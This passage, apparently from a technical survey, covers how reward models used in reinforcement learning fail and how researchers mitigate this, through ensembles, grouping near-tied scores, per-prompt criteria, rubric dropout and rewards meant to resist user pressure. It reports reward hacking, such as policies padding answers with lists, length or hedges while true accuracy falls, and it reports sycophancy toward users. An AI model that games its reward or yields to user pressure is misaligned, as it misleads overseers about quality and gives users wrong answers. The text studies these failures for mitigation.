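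That diversity made ensembles useful. When the largest of these reward models chose among summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five separately pretrained models raised it to 90%.

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the reward models shared. Lists made up about 8% of dialogue responses in the preference data but roughly 50% after training, and summaries doubled in length. In one example, averaging corrected a single model's high score for an off-topic response. In another, every model gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't address the request.

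Three invented reward models show why averaging can fix one mistake but not another. The numbers are reward gaps for the user who doesn't eat meat, and a positive gap means the model scores the worse response higher.

| Comparison | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken minus curry | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Off-topic reply minus curry | 1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.4 | 1.35 |

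Only model A prefers the off-topic reply, so the other two models' scores correct the error. None of the three scores accounts for the user's diet, so the average doesn't either, and their close agreement makes the mistake look like a confident judgement. If model A subtracted 3 points from any dinner the user can't eat, its gap would be −2.5 and the average gap would be −0.5, which favours the curry, though a majority vote would still choose the chicken.

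Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. The same scores would result if the responses really were that good and the judges were right. They also calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In one test, four judges were worth about 1.5. That implies a ρ of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes make the others' errors look more correlated.

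They also had five judges choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the solution with the highest plain average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct solution. The best single judge chose correctly for 7.5%, a difference within sampling error. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting the judges by their error correlations were no more reliable than the plain average.

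Using models from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a policy with the average judgement of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain this kind of result mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that would be trained on the members' shared average reward, which includes any bias they share.

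Some ways of combining scores are also vulnerable to offsets that depend only on the prompt. Averaging the scores averages these offsets too, which doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank. But if the method takes the lowest score, and one model scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, that model's score will nearly always be the one used. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small training term that keeps r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) close to zero for each pair.

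Ensembles take more compute to run, and *UMM-RM* (2025) describes lower-compute versions in which several output layers share one network. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the models' weights, so scoring requires only one network. According to *WARM*, this works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay "linearly mode connected", which means that networks whose weights lie between theirs also perform well. But sharing a pretrained model also made Eisenstein and colleagues' lower-compute ensembles less diverse. Dou and colleagues found that adding weight averaging to AttnRM barely improved its accuracy.

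### Treating similar scores as ties

Reward models can also give different scores to equally good responses. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*. In their example, the prompt asks for a 2019 Wimbledon winner. One Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, slightly above Farah, at −18.8.

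Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures, in which ε is the largest difference that counts as a tie:

discriminative ability = P( r(x, a) > r(x, b) + ε, given that a is better than b ),

specificity = P( |r(x, a) − r(x, b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good ).

A reward model can rank every better response above every worse one and still have poor specificity, because continuous scores seldom tie.

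Their method needs no retraining. It scores each response four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's internal signals, and uses the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty. If two scores differ by g and have standard deviations v₁ and v₂, the estimated probability that they are within Δ of each other is

Φ( (Δ − g)/s ) − Φ( (−Δ − g)/s ), where s = √(v₁² + v₂²)

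and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The algorithm groups responses so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a group. It then ranks the groups by average score and uses the ranks as rewards.

For the Skywork models, Δ was 10 and the threshold was 80%. If both standard deviations are 3, two responses 4 points apart have a 92% chance of being equivalent and can share a group. At 12 points apart, the chance is 32%, so they can't share one. Djokovic and Farah are 18 points apart and would stay in separate groups.

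The table gives results on the part of RewardBench 2 that contains several correct responses to each prompt.

| Reward model | Specificity: original / grouped | Discriminative ability: original / grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% / 52.5% | 99.2% / 97.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% / 50.4% | 98.1% / 96.0% |
| GRM | 41.4% / 78.5% | 97.0% / 82.6% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% / 56.0% | 93.3% / 85.4% |

Grouping improved the average of the two measures for all four models, but it lowered all four models' results under the benchmark's own scoring by 6 to 23 points. That scoring requires every correct response to score higher than every incorrect one, so a single tie between a correct and an incorrect response counts as a failure.

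Viswanathan and colleagues then tested whether grouping reduces reward hacking. They trained a reward model on data in which 80% of pairs favoured following instructions and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the original scores first improved at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its responses with hedges. A policy trained on the grouped scores hedged less and kept most of its accuracy. Clipping extreme scores worked when 10% of pairs favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%.

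With the four public reward models, grouping improved 10 of 24 test results by more than one standard deviation, and Viswanathan and colleagues report no significant declines. But with Skywork V2 and a strong KL penalty, average accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4%. This drop didn't count as significant because one of the three runs had failed, making the standard deviation very large. Grouping also increased training time by about 15%.

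A reward model can be less sensitive to swaps between equally good responses and still respond more to the prompt. Specificity concerns these swaps, which shouldn't affect the score when the prompt stays the same. Context neglect concerns prompt changes that make a different response the better one, and these should affect the reward gap.

Grouping can reduce the harm from neglect but can't teach the missing preference. If the chicken and the curry fall into one group, they tie for both users, and the choice between them depends on how likely the reference model is to produce each one given the prompt. But grouping also removes small score differences that are correct. If a reward model had begun to score the curry slightly higher for the user who doesn't eat meat, grouping would remove that preference too. The risk is greatest for precise instructions, on which reward models already perform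 poorly.

### Criteria written for each prompt

A language model acting as a judge can work out what a prompt requires before it scores any response. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, have a model write criteria for each prompt, score the response on each criterion, and add up the scores:

S(x, y) = Σⱼ βⱼ · sⱼ(x, y),

where sⱼ is the score on criterion j and βⱼ is its weight. For a user who doesn't eat meat, one criterion could be "contains no meat", which the roast chicken would fail. This gives the prompt an explicit route into the score, and developers can read the criteria to see what the judge took from it. If the criteria leave out the diet, however, the judge may ignore it as well.

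On RewardBench's harder chat items, CARMO raised accuracy compared with a standard judging prompt from 65.6% to 85.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 80.4% to 82.4% for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 79.9% to 78.0% for GPT-4. Writing the criteria first and applying them to every response worked better than writing criteria and scoring in one step, which could judge two responses by different criteria.

Gupta and colleagues also used CARMO to label preference pairs for DPO. Compared with training on the original labels, this raised the Llama policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.9% to 19.3% and its raw win rate from 14.1% to 17.5%. The raw win rate rose more than the length-controlled rate for both this policy and a Mistral policy, so longer responses may account for part of the gains.

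These benchmarks don't show whether criteria reduce context neglect, because they don't compare the same responses under different prompts. Earlier tests of judges without written criteria gave mixed results. GPT-4 Turbo responded to Pitis and colleagues' request for bad examples far more than UltraRM did, but the generative judges in Tang and colleagues' tests did badly with long contexts. A judge that misses a requirement in a long document would probably also leave it out of its criteria.

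Policies can exploit written criteria too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared the judge used for training with a stronger one from another model family, and the training judge's score kept rising after the stronger judge's had peaked. Randomly leaving out about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step reduced this exploitation for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, without a measurable loss on the training task. The judge scores all responses in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair.

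*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds criteria during training instead. A judge compares responses that the reward model scored higher with others it scored lower, and looks for flaws that only the higher-scored ones have. Training then penalises those flaws. In principle, these could include ignoring the user's diet, but if every sampled response suggests meat, the lower-scored ones have the flaw too and the comparison can't reveal it.

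Judges that write out their reasoning are slow. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of 25 criteria, grouped into five qualities: accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. Two language models score training responses on each quality, and five small output layers learn to predict these scores from a frozen reward model. The 8-billion-parameter version scored four benchmarks about 21 times as fast as a judge that uses written criteria, and reached 69.5% on RewardBench 2.

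The method gains this speed by giving up criteria tailored to the prompt. The output layers still take the prompt as input, but the final reward gives each quality the same weight for every prompt. A response that breaks an explicit instruction and drops from 5 to 1 on compliance loses 0.8 points overall. It can recover this loss by gaining one point on each of the other four qualities, even if the instruction was the only thing the user cared about.

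### Rewarding answers that follow the evidence

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, train policies to change their answer when the evidence in the prompt changes, and to ignore the user's claim to expertise. Each of their 800 questions comes with two contexts whose evidence supports opposite answers. For example, a question might ask whether a bridge is safe, with one context reporting a clean inspection and the other reporting cracks. With either context, the user claims to be an expert and insists that the bridge is safe.

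For each context, a model first answers without any pressure from the user. Let b be that answer, y the policy's answer under pressure, and o the user's opinion. A separate language model estimates the probability that one text entails or contradicts another. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − contradict(b, y) |
| Context fidelity | entail(b, y) |
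| Position consistency, when the evidence opposes the user | entail(b, y) − contradict(b, y) |
| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | hedge(y) + entail(o, y), where hedge(y) is 1 for non-committal wording and 0 otherwise |
| Correctness, for mathematics and physics | entail(b, y) |

Unlike a mutual information term, this reward specifies how an answer should change. In each context, the policy gets a higher reward for agreeing with the answer that the evidence led to when there was no pressure.

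The agreement penalty lowers the reward for agreeing with the user even when the evidence supports them. The correctness term repeats the fidelity formula, so it only gives fidelity more weight. If a question has one correct answer, evidence for the opposite answer must be misleading, but the reward still favours following it, so the policy learns to trust the supplied evidence rather than check it.

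The most convincing results come from SycophancyEval, a separate test that applies pressure in ways the training data didn't. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and by 16 to 17 points for all five models tested. The rate of giving in when a user asked "Are you sure?" was already low and fell by up to 4 points.

The study's own measures are less reliable. They use the same kind of entailment scores as the reward, so training should improve them almost automatically. Some published figures also look wrong. The measure of how much answers differ between opposite contexts is an average probability, so it cannot be negative, but the value after the first training stage is −0.78. The final Llama-3.1 results for factual and opinion questions are identical to four decimal places.

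With that caution, the ablations suggest that the opposite contexts matter. Removing the position consistency term lowered the difference between answers under opposite evidence from 0.42 to 0.24, while the other measures changed little. Training didn't reduce sycophancy on moral questions or sycophancy towards users' framing of a problem, where a good response has to challenge the premise. Emotional pressure on opinion questions remained about as effective.

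Mohsin and colleagues used the data only to train policies, but it could also train a reward model. The two unpressured answers to a question would form a preference pair whose order reverses when the evidence does, like the pairs in RPR. Adding the user's opinion to both prompts without changing the labels would also teach the reward model not to reward agreement for its own sake.
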